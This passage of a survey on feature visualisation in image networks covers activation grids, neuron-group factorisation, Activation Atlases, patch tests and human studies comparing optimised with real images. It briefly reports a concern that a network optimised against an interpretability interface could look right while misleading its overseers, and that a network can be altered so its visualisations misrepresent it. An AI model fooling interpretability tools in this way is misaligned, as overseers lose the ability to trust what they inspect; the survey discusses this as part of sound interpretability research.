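When n is 0, this is the ordinary dot product, and a larger n gives the angle more weight. For the target (1, 1), an image that activates only one neuron has a higher dot product than the mixed image if that neuron's value is more than twice what each neuron reaches in the mixed image. The threshold rises from twice to about 2.8 times with n = 1 and to 8 times with n = 4, the value used in Lucid's *Simple Activation Atlas*.

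The same objective can test which neurons can fire together at all. Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, applied it to pairs of GoogLeNet neurons, also with n = 4. For each pair, they aimed for 60 directions spaced evenly around the plane, including directions in which one or both values are negative, and started from five different noise images. In one early-layer pair, the neurons respond to gratings with opposite orientations. They rarely fire together on ImageNet photographs, and the optimiser had great difficulty activating both at once. Other pairs were also negatively correlated on photographs, but the optimiser didn't have the same difficulty with them.

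Recorded activations alone would not have been enough to distinguish these cases. The neurons in two further pairs were uncorrelated on photographs, but in one pair, increasing either neuron's activation reduced the other's proportionally, while in the other pair both activations could be high at once. The researchers show only a few pairs, so it is unclear how common each pattern is.

Carter and colleagues found that whitening the activation space can also improve the pictures, though they didn't fully understand why. Whitening corrects for some neurons usually firing together. Lucid averages the product of every pair of neurons' values over many recorded vectors, then multiplies the target by the inverse of the resulting matrix. If the average is 10 for A with itself, 10 for B with itself and 8 for A with B, the target (3, 1) becomes about (0.61, −0.39).

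The number for B is negative because, in these data, a value of 3 for A predicts about 2.4 for B. The actual value of 1 is lower than that, so the optimiser now pushes B down instead of up. Whitening thus emphasises what is unusual about a patch. It also makes the picture depend on a whole dataset, whereas the plain dot product needs only the network and one vector.

The length of the target vector v doesn't affect which image scores highest under the dot product, the cosine or the angle-weighted form, because doubling v either doubles every image's score or leaves it unchanged. The vectors (1, 1) and (10, 10) therefore get the same picture, and a patch of empty sky that barely activates the layer may look as vivid as a dog's eye. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues showed the length by scaling the area of each cell in the grid according to the length of its activation vector. The size of a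 cell shows how strongly the layer responded there, but not how many neurons were active.

### Neuron groups

A patch often contains several things, and a picture of the whole vector mixes them. It also doesn't show which neurons contributed what. If the picture shows a floppy ear, for example, any of GoogLeNet's floppy-ear detectors might be responsible. To separate the parts, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues looked for groups of neurons whose activations rise and fall together across the photograph.

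They first flattened the cube into a matrix A, with a row for every position and a column for every neuron. For mixed4c, that is 196 rows and 512 columns. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates A as the product of two smaller matrices, S and C, in which no number is negative. With six groups, S has 196 rows and 6 columns, and C has 6 rows and 512 columns. Each row of C is a direction, with a weight for every neuron in the group. Each column of S is a heat map of where that group is active. The activation vector at position p is then approximately

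h(p) ≈ Sₚ₁c₁ + Sₚ₂c₂ + … + Sₚ₆c₆,

where c₁ to c₆ are the rows of C. The two matrices contain 4,248 numbers in total, compared with 100,352 in the cube, so some detail is lost.

In an invented example with three neurons, two groups reproduce four patches exactly. Group 1 has the direction (2, 1, 0), and group 2 has (0, 0, 1).

| Patch | Activation vector | Amount of group 1 | Amount of group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
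| 1 | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | (4, 2, 3) | 2 | 3 |

The first two neurons always fire in the ratio 2 to 1, so they form one group. Patch 4 contains both groups, and the factorisation separates them, which a single picture of (4, 2, 3) would not. Because there are no negative numbers, groups cannot cancel each other out. In the researchers' experience, this restriction makes the groups more independent and meaningful but less efficient at representing the activations.

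Lucid finds six such groups in mixed4d for the photograph of the dog and the cat, and optimises an icon for each group's direction. It also estimates how much each group raises or lowers a class score, using the same activation-times-gradient formula that identifies tense images. The groups are ordered by where they peak in the photograph, from left to right.

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
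| Labrador retriever | 3.75 | 3.76 | −1.20 | 0.71 | −0.53 | −2.12 |
| Tiger cat | −0.51 | −0.31 | −1.98 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 0.77 |

The two leftmost groups strongly support "Labrador retriever" and count slightly against "tiger cat", while the two rightmost groups do the opposite. Group 4 supports both classes about equally, and group 3 counts against both. These numbers are only estimates, but they link combinations of neurons to the network's output.

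Groups found in one photograph don't carry over to another. In the invented example, a new photograph might activate only the first neuron, giving (4, 0, 0). The closest the two old groups can come is (3.2, 1.6, 0), which wrongly has the second neuron firing. This happens because the first photograph had no patch where one of these neurons fired without the other. Researchers can instead fit one set of directions to many images, but then the directions have to suit all of them.

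According to Carter and colleagues, a major weakness of visualising activations is that it shows only one input at a time. A grid made from one photograph of a dog can't show whether the same neurons combine in the same way for other dogs, or what else they respond to together.

### Trusting the pictures

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls its own interfaces speculative and discusses two reasons for doubt. One is that a neuron may not mean the same thing in every photograph, or its icon may not represent that meaning accurately. Semantic dictionaries assume that the meaning is consistent and the icon is accurate. To support these assumptions, the researchers cite their earlier checks on GoogLeNet, which included the diversity term and real images that activated the neurons to different degrees.

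They acknowledge that polysemantic neurons don't fit this assumption. They suggest showing several icons for such a neuron, or building the dictionary from directions other than single neurons. They also think a detector can be useful without being flawless, and that its mistakes can be interesting. But their checks concerned single neurons, so they are weaker evidence for activation grids, where the picture has to represent hundreds of neurons at once.

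The second doubt is about attribution, the estimate of how much each neuron or group contributes to an output. Suppose a class score rises by 1 only if neurons A and B both fire. If we switch on A first, the score rises only when we add B, so B seems responsible for the whole increase. If we reverse the order, A seems responsible instead. Neurons that act together may therefore have no unique individual contributions.

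Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues consider this a minor problem between adjacent layers, because the relation between them is almost linear. Over longer distances they rely on their experience that attribution from high-level features to the output is much more consistent than attribution to the pixels. The figures for the dog and the cat depend on that experience, since several layers lie between mixed4d and the class scores.

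The researchers propose that a trustworthy interface should not lead its users to false conclusions about the network, and they admit that theirs could do better. They also see a danger in using such interfaces to train networks with human feedback, because a network optimised to look right in the interface might mislead the people who rely on it.

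## Mapping a million activations: the Activation Atlas

An activation grid covers only one photograph. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* extends the method to a million photographs and arranges the results on one map.

In 2014, Andrej Karpathy made a related map by placing photographs with similar activations in a network near each other. Viewers had to guess which features of the photographs made their activations similar. Carter and colleagues also arranged their map by similarity of activations, but replaced the photographs with optimised images.

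### Building an atlas

The researchers ran a million random photographs from the ImageNet training set through GoogLeNet and recorded the activation vector at one random position in each. An atlas of the layer mixed4c therefore uses about one in 200 of the vectors these photographs produce there. The researchers avoided positions at the edge of the layer's grid, where the border of the image affects the values. They found that 100,000 vectors were often sufficient.

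The next step is to arrange vectors of 512 numbers on a flat page. Two algorithms for this, UMAP and t-SNE, first find which vectors are close together in the original space. They then move points around the page until, as far as possible, the same vectors are close together there. The axes don't stand for any neuron or property, and the distance between two far-apart groups is a poor guide to how different they are.

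The researchers laid a grid over the page and averaged the vectors in each cell, neuron by neuron. They then optimised an image for each average with the angle-weighted objective and put it in the corresponding cell. In some versions, the size of the image shows how many vectors went into the average.

The Activation Atlas also labels each cell with the class it most supports. The labels come from estimating each vector's contribution to every class score as activation times gradient, as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* does for neuron groups, and averaging the results within the cell. In mixed5b these estimates are straightforward, because the class scores depend linearly on the activations. In early layers the labels are fairly arbitrary. A patch of texture is weak evidence of the class without its surroundings, so its average contribution to any class is very small.

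### Letters and words

Carter and colleagues compare neurons to letters. The alphabet is enough to write any English word, but a learner finds out much more about what English can express by seeing how letters commonly combine into words. Similarly, optimised images of all 512 neurons in mixed4c would in theory cover the whole layer, but GoogLeNet rarely uses a neuron in isolation, so the researchers map the combinations that occur often.

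The comparison also explains why the Activation Atlas starts from real photographs. There are 456,976 strings of four letters, and only a few thousand of them are words. Reading a newspaper is a better way to learn the words than trying the strings one by one.

However, many neurons in GoogLeNet seem to mean something by themselves, unlike letters. The researchers also use the comparison inconsistently, since elsewhere in the article they call the atlas itself an alphabet of simple concepts that combine to form more complex ones. Both descriptions can be true, because each layer builds on combinations from the layer before it.

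### What GoogLeNet's atlases contain

The atlas of mixed4c has a region of animal heads. The heads are mostly generic arrangements of eyes, fur and noses, with little separation into species. Different kinds of fur appear below them, followed by legs and feet on various surfaces, and then bare ground, which gradually turns into sand, beaches and water. Other regions contain fruit, lettering and people.

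Few ImageNet classes are for people, though people appear in many of the photographs. In the atlas's region of people, the labels are for things that people use or wear, such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie", so the presence of a person apparently makes GoogLeNet more likely to predict "hammer".

Atlases of successive layers show these regions forming. Mixed4a has one vague area for mammals, and by mixed4b animals and people have separated. In the cells that support "cabbage", mixed3b shows a nonspecific texture, mixed4c shows leaves that could belong to any plant, and mixed5b shows leaves curved into balls.

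Some combinations appear only in later layers. Sand and water have separate cells in mixed4c, and both support "sandbar", but in mixed5b a single image contains both. Carter and colleagues interpret this as GoogLeNet forming a new concept from two old ones. Part of the change may simply occur because each position in a later layer responds to a larger part of the photograph, which makes a single activation vector more likely to cover both the sand and the water.

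To see how GoogLeNet recognises one class, the researchers faded out the cells that contribute little to it. For "fireboat" in mixed4d, the remaining cells showed windows, cranes and water. The cells with windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", but water also counts towards a fireboat and buildings towards a streetcar. The same combination of neurons can therefore contribute to several classes, and the later layers have to use the rest of the photograph to choose between them. The researchers say they cherry-picked these examples.

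### Scuba tanks, sharks and baseballs

Studying one class is slow with an atlas of all the activations, so the researchers also made atlases from only the vectors that matter to that class. They could keep the vectors that contributed more to that class than to any other, or all those that contributed a lot to it. For "snorkel", the second method can include patches showing fish. Such a patch may contribute most to some kind of fish, but it also supports "snorkel" because fish and snorkellers often appear together.

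Carter and colleagues found background scenery in many of these class atlases. The atlas for "ibex", a wild goat, shows rocky hillsides as well as horns and brown fur.

The researchers then compared pairs of similar classes by placing each image further left or right according to which class it supported more. When they compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", something round, shiny and metallic appeared on the scuba side. The activations behind it also strongly supported "steam locomotive". The researchers concluded that GoogLeNet recognises air tanks partly with its locomotive detectors.

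"Activation Atlas" compares "grey whale" with "great white shark" and shows an image on the shark side that looks like a baseball. It suggests that the same detector responds to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. In the atlas of mixed5b for "great white shark", the activations behind this image also support several kinds of ball, most strongly "baseball".

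These cases resemble the polysemantic neuron for cats and cars, but here a whole activation vector seems to have two uses, so looking at all the neurons together doesn't always remove the ambiguity. A cell may instead have averaged patches of sharks with unrelated patches of balls, in which case no single patch's vector had both uses. The researchers tested their interpretation by editing photographs.

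### The patch test

The researchers pasted a small picture of a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and GoogLeNet's top label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the top label became "baseball". They made similar edits for the other pairs. For example, they added a picture of noodles to a photograph of a frying pan, because noodle-like images had appeared on the "wok" side of that comparison.

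They then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images of the class in question. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images. The rate rose to about 1 in 2 when the researchers chose the best of the four corners and the best patch size for each image. Because they counted the best of several attempts, this rate would be higher even if no corner were better on average. OpenAI, whose researchers worked on the atlases with Google's, reported that the noodles succeeded 45% of the time and some other patches up to 93%.

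A patch might work merely by covering part of the whale, so the researchers compared each one with a patch of random noise, which covers just as much of the photograph but doesn't look like a baseball.

The test is stronger evidence than the atlas alone. People looked at an optimised image, decided what it resembled, and predicted that an ordinary picture of that thing would change the network's answer. If the optimised images had misled them, most of the predictions should have failed. But the researchers chose the patches by hand and tested only one network. They also warn that many comparisons yield no such patch and that many images in the atlas have no such effect. Patches that other researchers produced by optimisation change a network's answer far more reliably.

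A successful patch also doesn't show which neurons were responsible. Adding a baseball to an image changes activations throughout the network, and the neurons in the atlas cell used to choose the patch may account for only part of the effect. Measuring their share requires changing the activations directly.

*From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) makes this separation in three newer networks. For 16 correctly classified bird photographs per network, it ranks neurons by activation times gradient and selects groups of 1, 4, 8 and 16. It then optimises images for these groups and, in a separate experiment, intervenes on the original activations to measure the groups' effect on the decision. The optimised images are never fed back into the network as causal evidence. The interventions support the claim that the groups affect the decision, but they don't show that every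 visible detail in the images is meaningful.

### When the average matches no patch

Each image in an atlas represents an average of activation vectors, which may not resemble any of them. Suppose that set P from the earlier example falls into one cell. Half its patches give neurons A and B the values (4, 0), and half give (0, 4). The average is (2, 2), a combination that no patch in P produces. A viewer of the resulting image could easily conclude that the two neurons often fire together.

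Set Q, where half the patches give (4, 4) and half give (0, 0), also averages to (2, 2). The atlas would show the same image for both sets, although the neurons never fire together in P and fire only together in Q. Averaging discards the covariance, which is what distinguishes the two sets.

A good layout reduces the problem. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are about 5.66 apart, so UMAP should put the two halves of P in different places, and a fine enough grid would then give each half its own cell. The risk is greatest with large cells and at the borders between groups.

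A cell whose average vector is much shorter than its typical vector probably mixes different combinations. Every vector in P has length 4, but their average has length 2.83 because they point in different directions. In Q, the mean length of the vectors and the length of their average vector are both 2.83.

The class labels are less affected, because they are computed by averaging the contributions of individual vectors, not from the vector (2, 2). But the label of a mixed cell can still describe only some of its patches.

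Something like this seems to happen in GoogLeNet. In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) collected 300,000 activation vectors, one per image, and grouped them in the full activation space instead of in a two-dimensional layout. One group in mixed5a contains 398 vectors, from photographs of both birds and dogs. The image optimised for the group's average vector looks like a bird's face in left profile combined with a dog-like face in right profile. Two branches lead away from this group, one mainly of birds' faces and the other mainly of mammals' faces.

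The example shows that grouping vectors in the full space doesn't by itself prevent misleading averages. Rathore and colleagues also optimise images for individual vectors in a group, so a user can check whether any single image looks like both a bird and a dog.

### Layout and grid

No flat map can preserve all the distances in activation space. For example, if four patches each activate a different one of four neurons with the value 4 and leave the other three at zero, every pair of patches is 5.66 apart. Four points on a page can't all be the same distance from each other, so the layout algorithm has to put some of these pairs closer together than others.

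Rathore and colleagues argue that averaging vectors by their position on such a page can introduce errors, because some neighbours on the page aren't neighbours in activation space. Their alternative divides the vectors by length into 70 overlapping ranges, then groups vectors that lie close together within each range. Because the ranges overlap, two groups can share a vector, and the method links groups that do. This produces a network with branches and loops.

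In mixed4c, the researchers found a group of 381 vectors, mostly from images with the seemingly unrelated labels "rugby ball", "Indian elephant" and "wig". Two branches lead from this group, one to animals' legs and the other to human faces. The photographs of rugby players and elephants contain both features, and those of wigs contain faces. When the researchers marked the vectors from these branches on UMAP and t-SNE layouts, the points were scattered across the whole page, so an atlas based on either layout would have hidden the connection.

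They also checked that the branches weren't an artefact by taking about 86,000 vectors from the same part of activation space. Those from the branches formed clusters distinct from their neighbours. This check supports only one of the few examples they describe. Their method also depends on several settings, such as how far the ranges overlap and how close two vectors must be to count as neighbours.

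Carter and colleagues also tried grouping the vectors in activation space, using three clustering algorithms. They judged the resulting images worse and harder to interpret than those from the grid, but they describe this judgement as subjective, and a clearer image isn't necessarily more accurate. They also wanted users to be able to zoom in, which is easy with a grid because its cells can be divided further.

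"Activation Atlas" acknowledges that the layout can change considerably with the settings of UMAP or t-SNE. It compares the size of the grid cells to the width of the bars in a histogram. If the cells are too large, averaging can hide important features. Smaller cells help, but each averages fewer vectors, and the map has more images to inspect. Some versions therefore shrink the cells as the user zooms in.

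Paths across the map require similar caution. The researchers traced one path through the fruit region along which the number of fruits increases, and another among the people that goes from a single person to a crowd. They drew these paths on the page afterwards and don't know what route the paths take through activation space.

The layout also makes atlases hard to compare. UMAP arranges each layer separately, so similar features appear in unrelated places on different maps. The researchers say this also prevents useful comparisons between two slightly different networks. A developer who retrained a network couldn't easily use atlases to find out what had changed.

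### What the photographs leave out

Even with a perfect layout, an atlas could only show combinations that occur in the sampled photographs. Carter and colleagues used GoogLeNet's training images to find out what it had learned to recognise. A network that will be used on other photographs needs an atlas made from those. The uniform skin colour of the people in their atlases may also reflect the data, as the researchers suspect.

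They consider the loss of compositional structure another serious limit. In their analogy, the atlas lists words without showing how to spell them. Suppose a layer can combine any of ten textures with any of ten shapes. Twenty directions would describe all 100 combinations, but an atlas needs a separate place for each one. It doesn't show that two distant cells share a texture, and it has no cell for a combination missing from the photographs.

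Adding neurons, as in the black-and-white mosaic, shows the parts and the result together, but only for a few directions at a time. The researchers suspected that matrix factorisation could help combine the strengths of the two methods, but they didn't know how.

### A map of neurons

NeuroCartography, a 2021 system for exploring GoogLeNet, maps the neurons themselves. Each point is one neuron, and neurons that tend to fire on the same images lie close together.

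For each neuron, the system finds the 200 images, out of about 1.2 million, that produce its highest values. It compares neurons in the same layer by how many of these images they share, then checks whether they are active in the same parts of the images. Neurons for cars and neurons for roads may share many images, but they respond to different parts of them, so the system groups them separately. Neurons 460 and 483 in mixed4c are active in much the same places, so the system groups them together.

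The map uses a looser criterion and ignores where in the image the neurons are active. The system gives every neuron a list of numbers and adjusts the lists so that neurons that share a top image become more similar and randomly chosen neurons become less similar. UMAP then arranges the neurons on a page. Neurons for cars and roads should end up near each other, even though they belong to different groups. Neurons that detect watermarks lie far from all the others, because a watermark can appear on a photograph of anything.

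This approach can distinguish sets P and Q, which averaging can't. If the patches in P come from photographs of single dogs, A and B have no top images in common. If Q's active patches come from separate photographs, the two neurons share all of them. But the map only shows co-firing between pairs of neurons on their strongest images, so it doesn't show what three or more neurons represent together, or how neurons behave when they fire moderately.

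Polysemantic neurons are also hard to place on a map of neurons. Neuron 55 in mixed4e belongs near both the cat neurons and the car neurons, but the map has only one place for it. An activation atlas can show it contributing to cells in both regions.

A map can also show directions learned from many activation vectors. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses UMAP to arrange such directions for parts of mixed4b and mixed4c. The directions specific to animals seem to form a continuous structure on both maps. Each point on these maps is a component that can combine with others, whereas a cell in an atlas represents components already combined.

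### Atlases for images of tumours

Carter and colleagues judged their atlases by eye, apart from the patch test. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), Gustav, Wolf and colleagues asked four pathologists to label the images in atlases of UNI, a network for medical images. UNI is a vision transformer, which divides an image into small squares and repeatedly exchanges information between them. It also keeps a separate vector, the class token, that describes the image as a whole.

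The researchers kept UNI's weights fixed and trained only a final layer to classify small images of stained tissue. One dataset has 100,000 images from colorectal cancer slides, in nine categories such as fat, muscle and tumour. The other datasets contain five, eight or eleven types of cancer from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection.

For the atlases, they recorded the class token in layer 14 of 24. They chose this layer after inspecting all of them on the colorectal images, because earlier layers mainly captured simple patterns and later ones produced more fragmented maps. They arranged the vectors with t-SNE, divided the layout into a grid, and averaged the vectors in each cell. The grid was 10×10 for the colorectal images and 20×20 for the cancers. For each cell, they then optimised an image so that its activations matched the average as closely as possible. This objective takes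 the vector's length into account, unlike the one for GoogLeNet's atlases.

They used Fleiss' κ to measure how much the pathologists agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Images in the atlas | Categories | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tissue | Nine tissue types | 0.58 |
| Five cancer types | Adenocarcinomas merged | 0.82 |
| Five cancer types | All separate | 0.59 |
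| Eight cancer types | Adenocarcinomas merged | 0.30 |
| Eleven cancer types | Adenocarcinomas merged | 0.37 |
| Eleven cancer types | All separate | 0.11 |

Adenocarcinomas are cancers of gland-forming tissue, and those from different organs can look very similar. Merging them helped, but agreement was high (0.82) only in the smallest set. The number of categories can't explain this, because the sets of five and eight types both have four categories after merging. The set of eight includes two kinds of kidney cancer, while the categories in the set of five, such as melanoma and lymphoma, are more distinct.

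Gustav and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the diseases themselves, since the pathologists also agreed less about real images of the cancers that are hard to tell apart. That is probably part of the explanation, but the classifier was 82% accurate on the five types and 86% on the eleven, so the network could still separate types that the atlas images didn't make clear. The network made its decision from the final layer, while the atlas shows layer 14, and averaging may also have removed some of the differences. An atlas cell can also contain several cancers, in which case no single label for its image is correct.

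In the same study, agreement between pathologists (κ) on colorectal tissue was 0.75 for real images, 0.58 for atlas images and 0.31 for images optimised for the class scores alone. Starting from real activations may have made the atlas images easier to recognise, even after averaging. The comparison is rough because the atlas images and the class images may not contain the same mix of tissues. Agreement between pathologists also doesn't show that an image represents the network accurately.

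## Tests of optimised images against real images

People can agree about what an optimised image shows and still be wrong about the network. A more direct test is to have them predict from the image how a neuron will respond to a photograph. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to try this on neurons in a network's intermediate layers.

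### Choosing between two photographs

The researchers used GoogLeNet and the optimisation method from *Feature Visualization*. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs in the middle of a screen. One gave a particular neuron a very high average value over all positions, and the other gave it a very low one. The researchers took the values before the ReLU, so low values could be negative. Nine reference images on one side of the screen also gave the neuron high values, and nine on the other side gave it low ones. The participant had to choose the photograph with the high value, and would be right half the time by guessing.

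In some trials the reference images were optimised, with the diversity term to make the nine differ. In others they were real images which, like the two photographs in the middle, had some of the most extreme activation values among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

In the first experiment, ten people who knew convolutional networks judged 45 neurons from across the nine Inception modules. They chose correctly in 82±4% of trials with optimised images and 92±2% with real ones (margins are two standard errors). Without reference images, they chose correctly close to 50% of the time. They were also more confident with real images than with optimised ones and, when they were right, answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

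To see how large this gap is, suppose participants are always right when they know the answer and guess otherwise. An accuracy of a then means that they know the answer in a fraction 2a − 1 of trials, which is 64% with optimised images and 84% with real ones.

The second experiment covered 80 neurons and had 23 participants, ten of them experts. It also varied the number of reference images.

| Experiment | Reference images | Optimised | Real |
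|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine high, nine low | 82±4% | 92±2% |
| Second | Nine high, nine low | 72±4% | 91±3% |
| Second | One high | 64±5% | 73±4% |

With nine high and nine low images, accuracy for optimised images was ten percentage points lower in the second experiment than in the first, while accuracy for real images hardly changed. The two experiments used different neurons and participants, so the 82% figure may not hold for other samples. The single-image condition matters because activation grids and atlases show only one optimised image for each vector. By the formula above, participants who saw one optimised image knew the answer in only 28% of trials.

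Real images were more helpful than optimised ones in most layers, from the early ones that detect stripes and colours to the later ones that detect parts of objects. Experts did no better than other participants, though a small difference would be hard to detect with so few people. To check whether published examples give too good an impression, Borowski and colleagues included nine neurons whose images looked especially easy to interpret. Accuracy was slightly higher for these than for randomly chosen neurons, but the difference wasn't significant.

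Real reference images may seem to have an unfair advantage in this task, because the photographs participants choose between are real too. The researchers reply that explaining a network is meant to show how it behaves on natural images. This is a good answer if the aim is to predict activations, but the task is a weaker test of whether people know what causes them. For example, if a neuron responds to branches and its top real examples all show birds on branches, a participant who thinks it detects birds will probably still choose the right photograph, because that one is likely to contain a bird as well.

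### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether people could predict how covering part of a photograph changes a neuron's activation. For example, someone who knows that a neuron responds to branches should predict that, in a photograph of a bird on a branch, covering the branch lowers the activation more than covering the bird. The researchers took photographs that strongly activate a GoogLeNet neuron and covered part of each with a plain square of 90×90 pixels, about a sixth of the picture. They made two versions of each photograph, using the positions, among all possible ones, that left the neuron's activation highest and lowest. Participants saw both versions and chose which one they thought activated the neuron more.

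Each of the five conditions had 50 online participants. One group saw nine optimised images for the neuron, another saw nine top real examples, and a third saw a mixture of the two. A fourth group saw real examples with everything blurred except the most important patch, and the fifth saw no reference images. The 18 neurons came from nine layers.

Participants shown optimised images were right in 67±4% of trials (the abstract gives 68±4%). Accuracy was 66% to 67% with the other three kinds of reference image and 60±3% with no reference images. Much of this success requires no knowledge of the neuron, since always choosing the version that leaves the main object visible gives 63±1%.

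Carelessness among participants doesn't explain the low scores, because the two first authors, who had designed the task, answered every trial themselves and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better. Accuracy varied much more between neurons than between kinds of reference image. For example, it was high for one neuron that seems to respond to yellow and black together, but close to chance for many others.

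This result is a problem for the argument that optimisation separates causes from correlates. If that separation were a large practical advantage, people with optimised images should have done better at this task than people with photographs. But the square may be too coarse to show the advantage. A square that covers a dog's eye usually covers much of its face too, so it makes little difference whether a participant has learned that the neuron detects eyes or faces. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size and shape limit the test's precision.

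### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether networks built since GoogLeNet have neurons that are easier to interpret. They might, because a larger network has more neurons to share its features among and so may need less superposition. The researchers repeated the task with two photographs on nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had been trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images. The experiment covered 767 neurons, and 76,000 responses passed the researchers' quality checks.

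Accuracy with real images was about 80% for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. Real images helped more than optimised ones in all seven networks tested with both. The researchers did not test optimised images for the two vision transformers because the usual method produced incoherent pictures.

The method's settings came from work on GoogLeNet and didn't suit the other networks. For each neuron, the researchers therefore searched for the strongest diversity term that still produced images with activations at least as high as those of any photograph in the dataset. Weak activation therefore can't explain why the optimised images were less helpful.

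One of the networks was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Its optimised images were significantly more helpful than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, which suggests that adversarial patterns are part of the problem. But real images were still far more helpful than its optimised ones, so these patterns are probably not the whole explanation.

The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two networks by asking about photographs at the 99th percentile of a neuron's values instead of the most extreme ones. These photographs still activate the neuron more than 99% of the dataset does. Accuracy fell sharply with real reference images and almost to chance with optimised ones. The high scores in the original task therefore apply only to a neuron's most extreme inputs, and a person who recognises those may still be unable to tell which of two ordinary photographs activates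 the neuron more.

Participants' confidence also predicted their accuracy less well with optimised images. Confident answers were correct more often than less confident ones for almost every network when the images were real, but for two networks at most when they were optimised.

### Paths through the network

The experiments with people can't show whether an optimised image fails because people misread it or because the network processes it differently from a photograph. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examined the second possibility. The paper first showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised images no longer represent how its neurons respond to photographs, with little change in its accuracy. It then looked for a similar mismatch in an ordinary GoogLeNet.

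The researchers used images optimised for the class scores in the last layer, because each of those scores is meant to detect a known class. If an image optimised for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same neurons in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. To test this, they recorded a layer's activations for both kinds of image and calculated the Spearman correlation between them. This correlation is 1 if both rank the neurons in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

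A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because two photographs of cats don't activate exactly the same neurons either, and a cat and an aeroplane activate some neurons in common. The researchers therefore rescaled the result using two comparisons between photographs:

similarity = (r_optimised − r_different) / (r_same − r_different).

Here r_optimised is the correlation between the optimised image and photographs of its class, r_same is that between photographs of the same class, and r_different is that between photographs of different classes. For example, correlations of 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30 would give a similarity of 0.1. The similarity is 1 when the optimised image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 when it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

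The similarity was close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers and rose only in the last third. Other measures of correlation gave the same result.

Some difference in activations is harmless, since an optimised image can have different colours and textures from a photograph and still show the right object. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for the early layers. But the similarity was also low in middle layers, where earlier work had found detectors for parts of objects. If the network recognises cats by their paws and ears, an optimised image that explains this should activate the paw and ear detectors.

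The result is relevant to how neurons act together because the comparison covers patterns of activity across a whole layer. An optimised image and a photograph can both score highly for "cat" while activating different combinations of neurons. A researcher who uses the optimised image to find which neurons together detect cats may therefore identify a combination that photographs rarely produce.

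However, the researchers tested only images optimised for class scores, not those in activation grids. Optimising for a class score need not reproduce a photograph's activations in the middle layers if another combination gives a higher score. Activation grids start from a photograph's activation vector in a middle layer, so their images should produce activations closer to the photograph's in that layer. The activations could still differ in earlier layers.

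### What the highest and lowest values determine

Geirhos and colleagues also asked how well a person could, in principle, use optimised images to predict a neuron's value f(x) for any other image x. They assumed that optimisation works perfectly and gives the person the images with the highest and lowest values of f, along with those values.

One possible strategy is always to guess the value halfway between the highest and the lowest. This guess is never wrong by more than half the range:

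|f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2.

The researchers proved that for many kinds of function no strategy can guarantee a smaller error. For each such function, another of the same kind has the same highest and lowest points but very different values elsewhere. The result holds for neural networks, including those that fit their training data as well as possible. The person also cannot always tell whether f(x) is closer to the highest value or to the lowest.

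An invented example with an image of only two pixels shows why. Let x and y be the brightness of the pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and consider two neurons:

f(x, y) = 0.9x + 0.1y and g(x, y) = 0.1x + 0.9y.

Two neurons, f and g, are each a weighted sum of two pixels. Each neuron has its highest value, 1, when both pixels are white, and its lowest, 0, when both are black, so their optimised images are identical. But if the first pixel is white and the second is black, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. The optimised images don't reveal this difference, even though the neurons are so simple.

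The researchers list only two cases in which the two extremes are enough for exact predictions: a function that never changes, and a weighted sum when the image has a single pixel, because two points determine a straight line. If a function is known to change slowly enough from one image to the next, the person can at least tell which extreme a new value is closer to.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that optimised images usually mislead people. Borowski's participants predicted activations much better than chance, perhaps because neurons in trained networks are far from arbitrary. Researchers also often look at several different optimised images for a neuron, which gives them more information than the theorem assumes. A short list of top real examples is similarly limited, since it also gives a neuron's values for only a few images.

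Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always looking at real examples as well.

### Stronger assumptions about natural images

One response to these results is to make optimised images more like photographs by using a prior, which is an assumption about what natural images look like. The wave representation from *Feature Visualization* is a weak prior and fails on many newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it to optimise images for a vision transformer's class scores in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, and fine waves were much stronger in the resulting images than in photographs.

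Their alternative, MACO, fixes the magnitude (strength) of each wave at its average over a set of natural images such as ImageNet. The optimiser can change only the phases, which determine where the waves' peaks lie. Fine waves therefore can't become stronger than they are in an average photograph. Experiments on human vision had shown that people recognise objects mainly from the phases, so the optimiser still controls what the image depicts.

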